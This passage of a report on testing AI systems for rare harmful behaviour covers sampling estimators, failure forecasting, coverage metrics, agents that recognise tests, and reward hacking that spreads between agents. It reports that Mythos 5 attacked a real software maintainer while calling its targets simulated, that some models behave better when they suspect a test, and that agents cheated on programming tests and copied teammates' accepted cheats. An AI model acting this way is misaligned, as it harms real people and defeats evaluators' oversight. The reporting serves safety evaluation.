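Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities, which testers of a real system wouldn't have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens and gives an estimate of zero. The recombination method overestimates probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

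Parulekar and Liu instead applied multilevel splitting to the activations, ranking them by how close the target token comes to being the model's top-ranked output. Their estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but the errors varied more from token to token.

Which method is better depends on what each kind of error costs. With true probability q and estimate p, one of Wu and Hilton's penalties is

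q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. Recombination does better than splitting under this penalty, but splitting does better or ties when errors in both directions are penalized about equally. A company deciding whether to release a model should probably worry more about underestimates.

A single token is still a long way from a harmful act. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given query, using importance sampling:

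1. They average the model's activations over unsafe examples and over safe ones, and subtract one average from the other.
2. They add this difference to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more common.
3. They bring the altered model closer to the original, for example by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. This keeps the weights from varying too much.
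4. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues report that 500 answers are enough to estimate the probability of a harmful answer when it is around one in 10,000. With plain sampling, 500 answers would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer.

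However, their reference values come from 10,000 plain answers per query, and they left out queries where none of those answers was harmful. If the true probability is one in 10,000, a query has a 37% chance of being left out, and any query that stays in gets a reference value at least as high as the true probability. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about probabilities that low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

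### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test a small set of queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a much larger set will be. They measure each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the value that this probability exceeds for one query in n. They find that −ln Q(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor with every tenfold increase in n.

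Suppose one query in 100 has a chance above one in a million (10^-6), and one query in 1,000 has a chance above one in 10,000 (10^-4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, one query in 10,000 will have a chance above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a chance above 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test set.

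Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

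Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which testers can calculate directly from its word probabilities. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full answers to 10,000 queries. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce the behaviour in more than half of its answers.

Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts, using 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to predict the risk in the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. Because they split the reworded queries at random, most of the original queries probably had versions in both sets.

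Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This may not hold for long, because users bring new tasks, attackers change their wording after a refusal, and companies connect agents to new tools. The models change too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software other people rely on. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attack activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, so good results for an earlier version would have been poor evidence of how the new one would behave.

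### Coverage of tools and topics

Some of an agent's actions do have numerical scales, because some software tools take numerical parameters. Bhardwaj defines boundary coverage as the share of these parameters' limits that the tests have reached. These limits mark the edges of the permitted range, which may be far from the failure boundary. Suppose an agent can issue refunds of $0 to $500 and must ask a manager about any refund above $200, but fails to ask between $200 and $250. Tests at $0 and $500 would both pass and give 100% boundary coverage.

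AgentAssay also measures coverage of tools, states, models and sequences of steps. For sequences, it borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If the tests produce d different sequences, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimated total is

d + f₁²/(2f₂)

If testers observe 40 different sequences, 20 of them once and 10 of them twice, the estimated total is 60, so coverage is 67%. An advantage over a catalogue of scenarios is that testers don't have to list the possible sequences beforehand. But the estimate can't account for sequences that only a very different kind of prompt would trigger.

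Bhardwaj's experiments compare versions of an agent rather than map its failures. A statistical summary of the agent's steps had an 86% chance of detecting a change in behaviour, while pass/fail results detected no changes. The 7,605 runs cost $227, about 3 cents each, so the tasks were presumably much simpler than those that cost $5 to $15 per run.

Testers could also build a grid like *DeepHyperion*'s, with topics along one side and styles of request along the other. Angell and colleagues' rewordings suggest that one test per cell would show very little, because two ordinary phrasings of the same question can carry very different risks. Testers would need to sample prompts within each cell and, as for a class of driving scenarios, complete about 300 runs without a failure to show that the cell's failure rate is below 1%.

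### Agents that call the test a simulation

Test results apply to real use only if the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. An agent may find clues that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside its test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

In AISI's security exercises, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. It wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

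Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment before the attack. They made up to 16 edits to the model's summary of its work so far, each adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the situation.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the team also added a section stating "do not attack", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

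This is boundary mapping along one parameter, the amount of evidence. The model's answers changed at about four edits, but its behaviour stayed the same across the whole scale. Testers who relied on its answers would have put the failure boundary in the wrong place. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The gap between answers and behaviour depended partly on the question, and was clear for only three models when the team simply asked whether the maintainer was real.

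Recognising a test can also make a model look safer. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models, but its reasoning more often mentioned that the situation might be a test of its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it identified the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests, always behaves well in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Then only about 300 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence about real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, clean runs provide no limit. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test may not solve this, because its written reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

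In April 2026, AISI urged similar caution about its sabotage tests. Claude Opus 4.7 never actively continued a sabotage attempt, while Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. But the tests covered few kinds of misbehaviour, and models were becoming more aware of being evaluated.

Mythos 5 justified attacking real people by saying they were simulated. This makes it harder for a developer to dismiss an attack in a simulation on the grounds that the model correctly said its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating failures in simulation as important evidence even when the model says it is in one.

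### Agents that copy each other's cheating

The rule of three also assumes that runs are independent, which may not hold when agents can read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

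Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted the same cheat in different records, changing only its label, and agents copied it far more often when it was marked as accepted. Rejecting cheats only partly solved the problem, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had examined a teammate's cheat and, in nearly every case, rejected it.

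At these rates, testing agents separately can greatly underestimate how often they cheat in a team. If each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If the check accepts that cheat and all 16 agents then see it, about 94% of them will cheat in the next round. Averaged over many teams, about two-thirds of agents would cheat in that round, compared with 7% in separate tests.

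Connected agents also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the outcomes of m agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured failure rate is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 256 agents and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 26.5, so the network provides about as much information as ten independent runs. Vaid built 12 networks of that size, each with one planted cheater. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly connected networks and 26% in clustered ones, but Vaid notes that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference, even with more than 9,000 agent runs.

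Testers of a multi-agent system should therefore count each team as one run. Showing that fewer than 1% of 16-agent teams misbehave would take 300 clean team runs, or 4,800 agent runs. If the first cheat is rare, testers can plant one to measure how often it spreads, and estimate separately how often a first cheat occurs. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that cheating will start and spread, much as multilevel splitting multiplies the chances of successive stages.

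The answer will vary between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat, which puts its rate of copying the cheat below about 3.5% in that setting. When Vaid gave the 256-agent networks a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.
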